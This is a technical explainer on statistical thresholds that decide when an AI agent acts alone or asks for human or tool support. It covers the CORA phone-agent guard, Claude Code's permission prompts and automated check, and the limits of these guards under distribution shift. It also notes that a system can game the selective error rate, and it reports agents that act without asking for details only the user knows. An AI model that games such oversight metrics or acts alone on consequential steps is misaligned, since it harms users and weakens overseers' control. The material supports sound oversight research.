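# Controlling how often an autonomous system wrongly acts alone: online thresholds without distributional assumptions

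## The decision to act alone or ask for support

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as answering a customer, running a command or ordering a test. Most agents can get help before they act. A person can check the draft, a database can supply a missing fact, or a stronger model can review a doubtful step. All such help is called support. Support takes time, money or somebody's patience, so an agent that asks for it every time is hardly worth having, but without any support it will make mistakes that a short consultation would have caught.

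A family of statistical procedures uses an adjustable threshold to make this choice. Each case receives a score, and the agent asks for support when the score reaches the threshold. The operator picks an acceptable error rate in advance, and the procedure adjusts the threshold as results come in to keep the actual rate near it over a long run of cases. The guarantee assumes very little about the cases, which can drift, cluster or arrive in the worst possible order.

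Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it, though Anthropic concedes that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Asking about every action does not solve this problem. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts. When a study swapped one plainly dangerous command into each session, 1,053 paid testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after fifty or more earlier prompts. An automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands now reviews actions by default on most subscription plans. It returns control to the user after three blocks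 in a row or twenty in a session, but Anthropic does not tie these fixed counts to a target error rate.

### One round

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into rounds, one per case. One of its test beds is a diagnostic assistant that works through patients from DDXPlus, a dataset for automatic medical diagnosis. Round $t$ goes as follows.

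1. The assistant receives the patient's main complaint and first symptoms and drafts a diagnosis, $y_0$.
2. A scoring function gives the case a number $s_t$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely support is to help.
3. If $s_t$ is below the current threshold $\lambda_t$, the assistant acts alone. The draft becomes the final answer and the round ends.
4. If $s_t$ is at or above $\lambda_t$, the assistant asks for support. It receives further history, examination findings and laboratory results, and produces a second diagnosis, $y_1$.
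5. With both diagnoses in hand, the system computes the benefit indicator $g_t$, which is 1 if the first diagnosis was wrong and the second right, and 0 otherwise.

The score has to predict whether this help would improve this system's answer, which is different from measuring the system's doubt. If both diagnoses are wrong, $g$ is 0 however unsure the assistant was. It is also 0 if the tests only confirm a correct draft. In the simplest version, the model itself produces the score. On maths problems, Kiyani and colleagues prompted the model to estimate how likely an expert's reply was to lead it to a different, correct answer.

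The reason for comparing the score with a cut-off comes from an idealized case in which the true probability of benefit is known. Kiyani and colleagues prove that an agent would then keep misses under a limit with the fewest calls by asking whenever that probability exceeds some cut-off, with a coin toss if necessary for cases exactly on it. A call on a case with a 60% chance of benefit prevents three times as many expected misses as a call on a case with a 20% chance, so calls should go to the most probable cases first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) derives a similar rule for an agent that can either keep searching for a missing fact or ask a busy person. There the cut-off is a number of failed searches, and it rises with the penalty for asking. In one worked case, the agent asks at once when the penalty is 1.5 or less, but only after six failures when it is 60.

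Leaving the choice to the language model works less well. Kiyani and colleagues let three models decide for themselves when to request the tests, with these results on the diagnostic task:

| Model | Correct alone | Correct with tests | Tests would have helped | Model asked | Missed-support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 37.4% | 36.9% | 10.6% | 23.4% | 70.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 49.8% | 76.5% | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% |
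| GPT-4o-mini | 44.1% | 54.7% | 20.3% | 54.0% | 27.6% |

The missed-support rate, one of several error rates an operator could choose to limit, is how often the model acted alone when the tests would have helped. For Gemini-2.5-Flash it was 52.8%, so the model asked for support in 47.2% of the cases where the tests would have helped. It asked in 47.1% of all cases, so asking at random at the same rate would have worked about as well. GPT-4o-mini chose better, asking in 72.4% of the cases where the tests would have helped, compared with 54.0% of all cases.

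In the Qwen row, the tests corrected 10.6% of the model's diagnoses, yet its accuracy dipped, so they must also have turned about 11% from right to wrong. The benefit indicator does not count that harm. All three models are small or ageing, and newer ones may be better at predicting when they need support, but an operator would still want to set the missed-support rate rather than accept whatever rate the model produces.

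The same round works for other kinds of support. An agent answering questions about a table can run an SQL query instead of relying on its own reading. A household robot can ask the resident where things are and what to leave alone. A maths solver can get a hint from a stronger model on a doubtful step. Only the definition of $g$ needs adjusting. The robot's plan is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong, so $g$ is 1 when support brings the plan closer to a reference plan.

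### Setting the threshold once, from past data

The older way to choose the threshold is to collect past cases with known outcomes, find the value that would have kept the error low enough on them, and keep that value fixed. Recent work still builds on this approach; for example, *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) takes its threshold from a pilot of independent task runs.

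*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents a version with an exact guarantee. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the past cases and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though they are not independent. Patients arriving during a worsening epidemic are not exchangeable, because later patients tend to be sicker.

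Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on past case $i$ had the threshold been $\lambda$, a number between 0 and some maximum $B$. Raising the threshold means asking less often, so the loss must never fall as $\lambda$ rises. The rule takes the largest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the target. (Angelopoulos and colleagues write it the other way round, with a larger parameter meaning more caution.) The expected loss on the next case is then at most $\alpha$. The extra $B$ is there because nobody has seen the next case, and the rule counts it as though it will be as bad as possible. With yes-or-no losses and a 5% target, that allowance alone exceeds the budget until there are 19 past cases, and with fewer the system simply has to ask every time.

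The proof uses exchangeability to bound the expected loss on the new case. It considers the largest threshold that would keep the average loss over all $n+1$ cases, including the new one, at or below $\alpha$. That threshold depends on which cases are in the set, not on their order, and under exchangeability the new case is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at that threshold is therefore the average, which is at most $\alpha$. The threshold that the rule picks cannot be higher, because the rule assumes the worst about the new case, and a lower threshold never increases the loss. Without exchangeability, the argument fails because the new case may well be worse than a random pick from the set.

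### CORA, a guard for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to agents that operate a phone. The agent proposes one tap, swipe or typed entry at a time. Before the phone carries out this step, a model named the Guardian scores its risk, given the user's goal and the current screen. Steps that score at or below the threshold go ahead. The others go to a second model, the Diagnostician, which recommends asking the user to confirm, having the agent reconsider, or aborting. The score estimates harm rather than the benefit of support, but a high score also stops the agent from acting alone.

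The loss is 1 when a step is harmful and the agent executes it, and 0 otherwise. With 1,075 calibration steps and a 5% budget, the rule allows at most 52 harmful executions. Feng and colleagues report a calibrated threshold of 0.952. With this threshold, the agent executed 89.95% of the steps it proposed in a held-out pool of 1,075, and 2.42% of the steps, about 26, were both harmful and executed. A hand-picked threshold of 0.9 gave 1.86% harm and 89.02% execution. Calibration therefore raised the execution rate by only about one percentage point, and its main contribution was the guarantee.

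Feng and colleagues say a 1% budget means that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula divides harmful executions by all proposed steps, including those the Guardian stopped. The difference is small in their data, where harmful executions made up 2.42% of proposed steps and 2.69% of executed ones. But if an agent executed only one step in ten, half of its executed actions could be harmful without exceeding a 5% budget.

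The bound also applies only to the Guardian's gate. When the researchers tested the Diagnostician at the same threshold, execution rose to 93.30% of steps and executed harm rose to 5.67%, which was over the budget. This was presumably because the second model allowed steps that the gate had stopped.

### When the past stops resembling the present

How well a frozen threshold works depends on how closely the calibration data match later cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the expected loss when the two differ. If past case $i$ and the new case come from distributions that differ by $d_i$ in total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event, then the expected loss is at most $\alpha + B(d_1+\dots+d_n)$. Because the differences add up, 1,000 past cases with $d_i = 0.001$ each make the extra term equal $B$, the largest possible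 loss. The theorem then no longer rules out the worst loss every time, though actual performance may be far better.

Weighting the past cases restores the guarantee in full if the mix of inputs has changed but the relation between inputs and outcomes has not, and the operator knows the ratio of new to old input frequencies. Feng and colleagues weight cases by how often people use each app now compared with the calibration data. They have to estimate these ratios and cap the extreme ones, and they do not claim that the original guarantee still holds.

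Their outside test has a similar gap. On Harm-150, a set of 150 harmful phone tasks that people wrote separately from the calibration data, 4.37% of steps were harmful and executed. This measured rate is encouraging, but the theorem did not guarantee it, because there was no reason to think the new tasks were exchangeable with the old ones.

The system's own actions cause a subtler failure. When a phone agent taps "Send", the next screen differs from the one that would have appeared if it had stopped to ask. Steps within a task also depend on one another. Feng and colleagues keep whole episodes together when they split their data, which prevents near-duplicates from leaking between calibration and test but cannot make the steps within an episode exchangeable. The same problem could develop more slowly for the diagnostic assistant. If it starts ordering more tests, clinic staff may send it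 harder patients, and a threshold that suited the old patients will be wrong for the new ones. Reweighting helps little here because the shift depends on what the system does next.

### Guarantees for any sequence

The term "distribution-free" causes confusion because two related literatures use it differently. In conformal risk control, it means that the cases can come from any distribution, as long as they are exchangeable. In the online procedures, it means that the cases can be any sequence, even one chosen by an opponent with full knowledge of the algorithm.

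Unless the system always asks for support, no threshold fixed in advance can limit how often it wrongly acts alone without assumptions about the cases. For any such threshold, some sequence puts every case where support would help just below it, which makes the missed-support rate 100%. The threshold therefore has to change in response to results, and the guarantee has to cover the average over a run rather than the next case. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) gives such a procedure for a person and an AI system that work on a problem together over several exchanges. The threshold moves towards caution when the observed error exceeds its target and moves back when the error falls below it. The resulting bound requires no assumptions about the problems, the person or the AI system.

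In the procedure of Kiyani and colleagues, "with 95% probability" refers only to coin tosses that the procedure makes itself, because the inputs have no probabilities attached. If we rerun the procedure many times on the same sequence of patients, with fresh tosses each time, then in at least 95% of the reruns the missed-support rate will be no higher than the target plus a margin, regardless of where the patients came from. The margin shrinks as cases where support would help accumulate.

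Holding the sequence fixed is natural for a backlog of records that was complete before the system started, which theorists call an oblivious stream. An adaptive stream can react to what the system did earlier, as the phone's next screen does and as the clinic staff do with their harder patients. A different toss on Monday then leads to different patients on Tuesday, so there is no single sequence to hold fixed.

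The proof by Kiyani and colleagues nearly covers adaptive streams. It analyses each toss given everything that happened before it, which allows earlier actions to affect the current case. But it also treats the total number of cases where support would help as a constant, and on an adaptive stream that total depends on the tosses. The gap could probably be fixed by proving the bound for every possible total at once and accepting a somewhat wider margin, but the published proof does not do this. The theorem is therefore safest to read as a result about oblivious streams.

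The guarantee also depends on what the system learns after each round. Under full feedback, it always learns whether support would have helped. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* makes a similar assumption, since the whole transcript is available once an interaction ends. The diagnostic assistant would have full feedback if the hospital ran the tests on every patient anyway and the results arrived after the decision. Learning the true diagnosis later would not be enough, because it would show whether the first answer was wrong but not whether the tests would have corrected it.

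The assistant usually has only partial feedback, because it observes $g$ only on rounds where it asks for support, while the missed-support rate concerns the rounds where it doesn't ask. The rates in the table above could be computed only because the researchers had both diagnoses for every patient. If the threshold rose above every score, the assistant would stop asking, and the log would contain no misses, however many patients received a wrong diagnosis. Kiyani and colleagues therefore have the system also ask at random on a small share of low-scoring cases.

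## Choosing which error rate to hold down

Before setting a target, an operator must decide which errors to count and what to divide them by. Three rates are common, and a system that keeps one low can do badly on another.

Number the rounds from 1 to $T$. Let $a_t$ be 1 if the system asks for support on round $t$ and 0 if it acts alone, and let $e_t$ be 1 if its own output is wrong or harmful. As before, $g_t$ is 1 if support would have improved the output. Then

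$$\text{harmful solo actions per round}=\frac{\sum_t (1-a_t)\,e_t}{T},$$

$$\text{missed-support rate}=\frac{\sum_t (1-a_t)\,g_t}{\sum_t g_t},$$

$$\text{selective error rate}=\frac{\sum_t (1-a_t)\,e_t}{\sum_t (1-a_t)}.$$

The error rate can be measured over all rounds, over the rounds where support would have helped, or over the rounds on which the system acted alone. The support rate, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_t$, measures how often the system uses support to keep errors down.

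### One log, two thresholds

Suppose a diagnostic assistant sees 1,000 patients, and we later learn what it would have concluded for each with and without further tests. (The numbers are invented.) Without the tests, its diagnosis is wrong for 60 patients. The tests would correct 40 of those errors but not the other 20. The table compares two thresholds applied to the same patients and scores.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
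|---|---|---|
| Patients the assistant handled alone | 900 | 200 |
| Solo errors that tests would have corrected | 24 | 2 |
| Solo errors that tests would not have corrected | 14 | 14 |
| Harmful solo actions per round | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| Missed-support rate | 60% | 5% |
| Selective error rate | 4.2% | 8.0% |
| Support rate | 10% | 80% |

With a limit of 5% on every rate, the high threshold keeps harmful actions per round and selective error within the limit, even though the assistant skipped the tests for 24 of the 40 patients who needed them. The low threshold fixes this problem but pushes selective error over the limit.

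The selective error rate rose because lowering the threshold mostly removed correct diagnoses from the solo group. The 14 errors that tests could not correct stayed in, as they should if the score predicts benefit, and they make up a larger share of the smaller group. Patients are still better off. If the tests never turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one, 22 patients end up with a wrong diagnosis, compared with 44 under the high threshold.

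### Who needs which rate

The per-round rate suits whoever is responsible for the total harm, such as a hospital or its insurer, because multiplying it by the number of patients gives the expected number of harmful solo decisions. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls it the generalized risk. It is the risk to a patient who has just walked in, before anyone knows whether the assistant will act alone. Feng and colleagues limited this rate when they set a 5% budget for their phone agent.

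The selective error rate is more useful to a patient whose diagnosis nobody checked, and Traub and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. It also suits users of a chatbot that can decline to answer. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, limit the share of wrong answers among those the chatbot gives, while trying to keep "I don't know" replies rare.

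The missed-support rate is useful to the people responsible for the decision to ask. It excludes errors that support could not have fixed, and easy cases do not lower it, though they can greatly lower an error rate measured over all rounds. For Gemini-2.5-Flash on hard maths problems, Kiyani and colleagues found that a hint from a stronger model would have helped on only 4.2% of rounds. An agent that never asked would therefore make correctable errors on fewer than 5% of all rounds, but its missed-support rate would be 100%.

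Current agents do poorly by this measure. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents 130 phone tasks with details left out. An agent could infer some of the details from a record of 3,051 past events, but only the user knew the others. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, failed to ask for 55.8% of the details that only the user knew, and Gemini 3.7 Flash failed to ask for about 89%.

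Chest X-rays show how far the rates can diverge. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers software that would report normal films by itself and pass the rest to a radiologist. UK rules currently forbid this because a human must sign every report. In the studies the paper cites, software tuned for the job flagged over 99% of abnormal films but cleared only 28% to 67% of normal ones. If radiologists would catch every abnormality, the missed-support rate is below 1%.

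How much a patient can rely on a "normal" report depends on how common abnormal films are in the clinic. Suppose software flags exactly 99% of abnormal films and clears half of the normal ones. In a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 films are abnormal, it clears 451 films, one of which is abnormal, so the selective error rate (the share of cleared films that are abnormal) is 0.2%. In a clinic where 500 of every 1,000 are abnormal, it clears 255 films, five of which are abnormal, and the rate is 2%. The missed-support rate (the share of abnormal films that are cleared) is 1% in both clinics.

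All three rates treat errors as equally bad unless the operator weights them. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares a read-only search with an irreversible money transfer, each with a 20% chance of error. Replacing $e_t$ with a severity between 0 and 1 accounts for the difference in harm on average, but rare disasters can still occur when the average is low.

### What counts as a benefit

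The missed-support rate depends on how the operator defines $g$. If support counts as a benefit only when it corrects a wrong answer, as in the diagnostic task, a lucky guess is not a miss. This matters for the phone tasks, where Kimi K3 asked for only 15.9% of the details that only the user knew, yet satisfied 39.3% of the criteria that depended on them. It probably guessed many of those details correctly. Ning and colleagues count every unrequested detail as a miss, which is the better choice if the operator objects to guessing, even when the guess is right.

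A simpler definition sets $g=1$ whenever support changes the output. It needs no answer key, and Kiyani and colleagues consider it a strong proxy when the support is reliable. It can be badly wrong when the support is unreliable. On the diagnostic task, it would count a change as a benefit even when the tests turned a correct diagnosis by Qwen-2.5-7B into a wrong one.

Plans need a measure of quality. VirtualHome is a set of simulated household tasks, each with a reference plan. Kiyani and colleagues score a robot's plan by its longest common subsequence with the reference, meaning the longest list of steps that appears in both in the same order. If the reference is "walk to the kitchen, open the fridge, take the milk, close the fridge" and the robot leaves out opening the fridge, the common subsequence has three steps. They then tried two definitions of benefit on Gemini-2.5-Flash:

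- **Improved:** the supported plan scores higher than the robot's own plan, by any amount.
- **Strict:** the supported plan scores at least 0.5.

When the model decided for itself when to ask, its missed-support rate was 0.34 under the improved definition and 0.51 under the strict one. An operator with a limit of 0.4 would approve the agent under the improved definition and reject it under the strict one, even though its behaviour was the same.

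Under the strict definition, the model missed 51% of the beneficial cases. It asked on 63.2% of the tasks, so asking at random equally often would have missed only about 37% under any definition. The model therefore asked less often on the cases the strict definition counts than on the rest, probably because the definition, as published, does not depend on the robot's own plan. An easy task counts as a benefit if the supported plan is good, even when the robot's own plan was just as good and the model had no reason to ask. Also requiring the robot's own plan to score below 0.5 would remove those cases.

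The "improved" definition has the opposite weakness, since one extra correct step is enough for a plan to count as improved. For Qwen-2.5-7B, support improved 41.6% of the plans by this definition, but plan accuracy rose only from 8.4% to 9.6%. Kiyani and colleagues show that their procedure brings the missed-support rate to its target under either definition, so an operator cannot detect a poor definition by checking whether the target is met.

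None of these definitions subtracts the harm that support can do. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied a critic, a small model that watches an agent and interrupts when it predicts failure. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent fails without the critic, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate changes by

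$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p>d/(r+d)$. The critic was good at its job. Given a failing run and a successful one, it ranked the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet with the critic in place, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, on a question-answering benchmark fell from 64.0% to at most 38.5%.

The same formula explains the dip in Qwen's diagnostic accuracy. The model was wrong on 62.6% of patients. The tests corrected about 17% of its wrong diagnoses but made about 30% of its right ones wrong, so they would have raised accuracy only if the model had been wrong on more than about 64% of patients. Ordering tests for every patient would reduce the missed-support rate to zero but slightly lower the model's accuracy. An operator should measure $d$ in a pilot before capping missed support. Vasudev and colleagues propose a pilot of 50 tasks, run with and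 without intervention.

### The fewest calls under a cap

Given a definition of benefit, Kiyani and colleagues state the operator's problem as an optimisation. Call support as rarely as possible, subject to a cap on the missed-support rate:

$$\min_a\ \Pr(a=1)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(a=0\mid g=1)\le\alpha.$$

The threshold rule from the idealized case solves this problem if cases come from a fixed population and $v(x)$ is known, where $v(x)$ is the probability that support would help on case $x$ given everything available at decision time, including the system's own draft. Neither assumption holds in practice, but the solution is a target for real procedures.

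The problem resembles filling a knapsack with divisible goods, such as flour and rice, where the best method is to take the goods with the most value per kilogram first and then as much of the last one as fits. Here every call has the same weight and its value is $v(x)$, so the system should ask about the cases with the highest $v(x)$ first.

To prove it, let $a(x)$ be the probability that a rule asks on case $x$, and let $\pi=E[v]$ be the overall share of cases where support would help. A rule catches a share $E[a\,v]$ of all cases as beneficial calls, so the cap is the same as requiring

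$$E[a\,v]\ge(1-\alpha)\,\pi.$$

Now take the rule $a^*$ that asks whenever $v>\tau$ and never when $v<\tau$. Choose $\tau$, and the probability of asking when $v=\tau$, so that $a^*$ meets the requirement exactly. Let $a$ be any other rule that meets it. For every case,

$$(a-a^*)(v-\tau)\le 0.$$

If $v$ is above $\tau$, then $a^*$ is already 1 and $a$ cannot be larger. If $v$ is below $\tau$, then $a^*$ is 0 and $a$ cannot be smaller. Averaging over all cases gives

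$$E[(a-a^*)\,v]\le\tau\,E[a-a^*].$$

The left side is at least zero, because $a$ catches at least as many beneficial cases as $a^*$. Any target above zero makes $\tau$ positive, so $E[a]\ge E[a^*]$, which means no rule that satisfies the cap asks less often than the threshold rule.

Suppose 1,000 cases fall into four types, and support would help on 200 of them in expectation.

| Type | Cases | Probability of benefit | Expected benefits | Calls at a 20% target | Calls at a 10% target |
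|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 200 | 0.4 | 80 | 200 | 200 |
| C | 300 | 0.1 | 30 | 0 | 200 |
| D | 400 | 0.025 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 200 | 300 | 500 |

A 20% target requires catching 160 benefits, and 300 calls on types A and B catch exactly that many. A 10% target requires 20 more. Type C yields one benefit per ten calls, so the system has to ask about 200 of the 300 type C cases, chosen at random. The threshold is then 0.1. Skipping a type B case would save one call but require four extra type C calls to make up for it.

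Each tightening of the target requires more calls per catch than the last. The first 160 catches take fewer than two calls each, the next 20 take ten each, and catches from type D would take 40 each. A target of zero means asking every time. Operators can use a table like this to pick $\alpha$ by deciding how many calls they would accept to prevent one more miss.

The argument depends on what the cap covers. If the operator limits harmful solo actions per round, the same proof works with the probability that the draft is wrong in place of $v(x)$. Limiting the selective error rate also leads to ordering cases by that probability. Zhang and colleagues formulate this version as executing as many actions as possible without a check while keeping the selective error rate under a limit. Either cap favors handing over cases that support cannot fix, because this removes them from the count of solo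 errors. That is reasonable when a person takes over the whole case, but wasteful when the support is a database query that returns nothing useful.

The optimisation also assumes that every call to a person imposes the same burden. If the burdens differ, the knapsack argument still applies, but cases are ranked by $v(x)$ divided by the burden. The burden is often hard to know, because a question to a busy person delays everyone else's questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models it as depending on the person's availability and on what other agents need, and shows that an agent with other work to do may ask sooner, which adds to the person's load.

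### The coin-flip benchmark

An operator can meet any missed-support target $\alpha$ without a score by having the system ask with probability $1-\alpha$ on every round, whatever the case looks like. Each beneficial case then goes without support with probability $\alpha$, so the expected missed-support rate on any fixed sequence is exactly $\alpha$. With a 10% target and 100 beneficial cases, the actual rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

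To reach a 10% target, the system must ask for support on 90% of rounds if it decides by coin flip, but it needed to ask on only 50% with the threshold rule in the example above. A report that a system "keeps missed support at 10%" is therefore of little use without the support rate, which should be below $1-\alpha$, the rate the coin flip requires.

In three of the twelve combinations of model and task that Kiyani and colleagues tested, the model did no better than a coin flip. These were Gemini-2.5-Flash on diagnosis and, to within 0.2 percentage points, Qwen-2.5-7B on household plans and on maths. The model did better than chance in the other nine. The largest gap was for Gemini-2.5-Flash on maths, where it missed 14.3% of the beneficial cases and asked on 65.4% of rounds. A coin flip would have had to ask on 85.7% of rounds to miss as few. But support helped on only 4.2% of all rounds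 in that test, so a system with perfect foresight could have matched the model's missed-support rate by asking on 3.6% of them.

Researchers in conformal prediction have known this trick for some time. Their methods return a set of possible answers that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, say 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a trivial rule that returns every possible answer with probability $1-\alpha$ and none otherwise. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) and *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) give versions that follow a fixed schedule and ignore the data. The 2026 paper uses its version as a baseline.

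A fixed schedule would not work for missed support. If the system skips every tenth round and the beneficial cases fall on those rounds, it misses all of them. The coin flip is safe because nobody who fixes the sequence in advance can know which rounds the system will skip.

A system can game the selective error rate in a different way, by acting alone only on a few very easy cases. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, guard against this by requiring a minimum share of solo actions as well as limiting selective error. If a system never acts alone, the denominator of its selective error rate is zero. Yu and Liu leave the rate undefined in this case, while Lee and colleagues set it equal to the target by convention.

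Another response is to combine errors and the burden on the user into one score. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) plant several gaps in each programming task and record recall, the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, and precision, the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, 14.5% in this case, so an agent cannot score well by asking many irrelevant questions.

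A combined score also fixes how much weight misses get relative to needless questions, and the operator may want a different weighting. On the software engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 35.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 29.9%. Yet Claude resolved more of the gaps (34.6% compared with 27.0%) and completed more of the tasks (9.4% compared with 1.3%). Its score was lower because its precision was lower. An operator who cares mostly about misses would rank Claude higher. Kiyani and colleagues avoid the problem by setting every method to the same missed-support rate and comparing how often each one asks.

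## Moving the threshold when every outcome is seen

Once an operator has chosen an error rate and a target for it, the procedure can find a threshold that meets the target by trial and error under full feedback. The threshold drops after each error, so that the system asks more often, and rises slightly after each round without an error.

Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the system made an error on round $t$ and 0 if it didn't. The update is

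$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t-\eta\,(\text{err}_t-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target and the step size $\eta$ sets how far one outcome moves the threshold. An error lowers the threshold by $\eta(1-\alpha)$, and an error-free round raises it by $\eta\alpha$. With a 20% target, each drop is four times as large as each rise, so the threshold stays level only if one round in five is an error.

For the missed-support rate, only rounds where support would have helped count, so only those rounds should move the threshold. An error on such a round means that the system acted alone because the score was below the threshold:

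$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t-\eta\,g_t\,\big(\mathbf 1\{s_t<\lambda_t\}-\alpha\big).$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. This rule needs $g_t$ even on rounds where the system acted alone. Kiyani and colleagues modify the rule for the case where $g_t$ is visible only after the system asks.

### Ten patients

In this invented run, the target is 20%, the step size is 0.1 and the threshold starts at 0.50. A miss therefore lowers the threshold by 0.08, and a useful call raises it by 0.02.

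| Round | Threshold | Score | Action | Would tests help? | Result | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | Ask | Yes | Useful call | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.30 | Alone | No | No change | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.51 | Alone | Yes | Miss | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.47 | Ask | No | No change | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | Ask | Yes | Useful call | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.20 | Alone | No | No change | 0.46 |
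| 7 | 0.46 | 0.71 | Ask | Yes | Useful call | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.35 | Alone | Yes | Miss | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Ask | No | No change | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.42 | Ask | Yes | Useful call | 0.42 |

The tests would have helped six patients, and the assistant missed two of them, a rate of 33%. A threshold fixed at 0.50 would have missed three (rounds 5, 8 and 10) but made four calls instead of six. It would also have caught the patient in round 3, whom the moving threshold missed because it had just risen to 0.52. The needless calls in rounds 4 and 9 didn't affect the threshold, because the missed-support rate doesn't count them.

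### The proof

Suppose the threshold starts between 0 and 1, and let $N$ be the number of rounds so far on which support would have helped. The proof first shows that the threshold stays within a fixed range, then that a large excess of misses would have pushed it outside.

1. The threshold never falls below $-\eta(1-\alpha)$. It drops only after a miss, and a miss requires a score below the threshold. Scores are never negative, so the threshold was above 0 before the drop, and one drop takes it down by $\eta(1-\alpha)$.
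2. It never rises above $1+\eta\alpha$. It rises only when the system asks, which requires a score at or above the threshold. Scores never exceed 1, so the threshold was at most 1 before the rise, and one rise adds $\eta\alpha$.
3. Now add up all the updates over $T$ rounds. Every threshold between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. (Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes.) If $M$ is the number of misses, what remains is
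$$\lambda_{T+1}=\lambda_1-\eta\,(M-\alpha N).$$
4. Rearranging gives the gap between the missed-support rate and the target:
$$\frac{M}{N}-\alpha=\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_{T+1}}{\eta N}.$$
5. By steps 1 and 2, the numerator on the right is at most $1+\eta$ in absolute value, so
$$\left|\frac{M}{N}-\alpha\right|\le\frac{1+\eta}{\eta N}.$$

The table matches step 4. The threshold fell from 0.50 to 0.42 over six beneficial rounds, so the gap is $0.08/(0.1\times 6)$, or 13 percentage points, which is the difference between 33% and 20%. The bound in step 5 is uninformative after so few rounds because it allows a gap of more than 100 points. After 1,000 beneficial rounds, it allows 1.1 points.

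Step 3 also shows that the threshold equals its starting value minus $\eta$ times the running total of misses in excess of the budget. The threshold therefore depends on every outcome so far, even though each update uses only the latest one.

The starting value matters mostly at the beginning of a run. Steps 1 and 3 together give

$$M\le\alpha N+\frac{\lambda_1}{\eta}+(1-\alpha).$$

If the threshold starts at 0, the number of misses exceeds the budget $\alpha N$ by at most one at every point in the run. However, the system asks for support often until the threshold rises. With the step size and target from the table, the threshold needs at least 25 beneficial rounds to climb from 0 to 0.50, which could take hundreds of rounds in total when support rarely helps.

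The proof involves no randomness, and the bound holds for the sequence that actually occurred. With full feedback, the guarantee therefore covers adaptive streams as well as oblivious ones.

The cancellation in step 3 also applies beyond thresholds. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) proves it for any parameter updated by gradient descent with a constant step size, a method that moves the parameter a little in whichever direction would have reduced the latest loss. The average gradient goes to zero exactly when the parameter grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The paper uses this result to correct biased forecasts, fit chess-style ratings and control error rates.

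### Adaptive conformal inference

The update comes from forecasting. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, wanted ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time even as conditions change. A standard method makes each range wide enough to have covered 90% of recent outcomes, which fails if the future is more volatile than the past. They let the nominal error level vary instead. It starts at $\alpha_1=0.1$, and the range on round $t$ is wide enough to have covered a share $1-\alpha_t$ of recent outcomes. Then

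$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and $\gamma$ is the step size. This is the threshold update with $\alpha_t$ in place of $\lambda_t$. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the range becomes infinite and cannot miss, just as a system that always asks cannot wrongly act alone.

Their bound on the gap between the average error and the target after $T$ rounds is

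$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With a starting value of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, this is about 0.18 after 1,000 rounds and 0.018 after 10,000. The theorem therefore allows a forecaster with a 10% target to be wrong on up to about 28% of the first 1,000 rounds, but only about 11.8% of the first 10,000.

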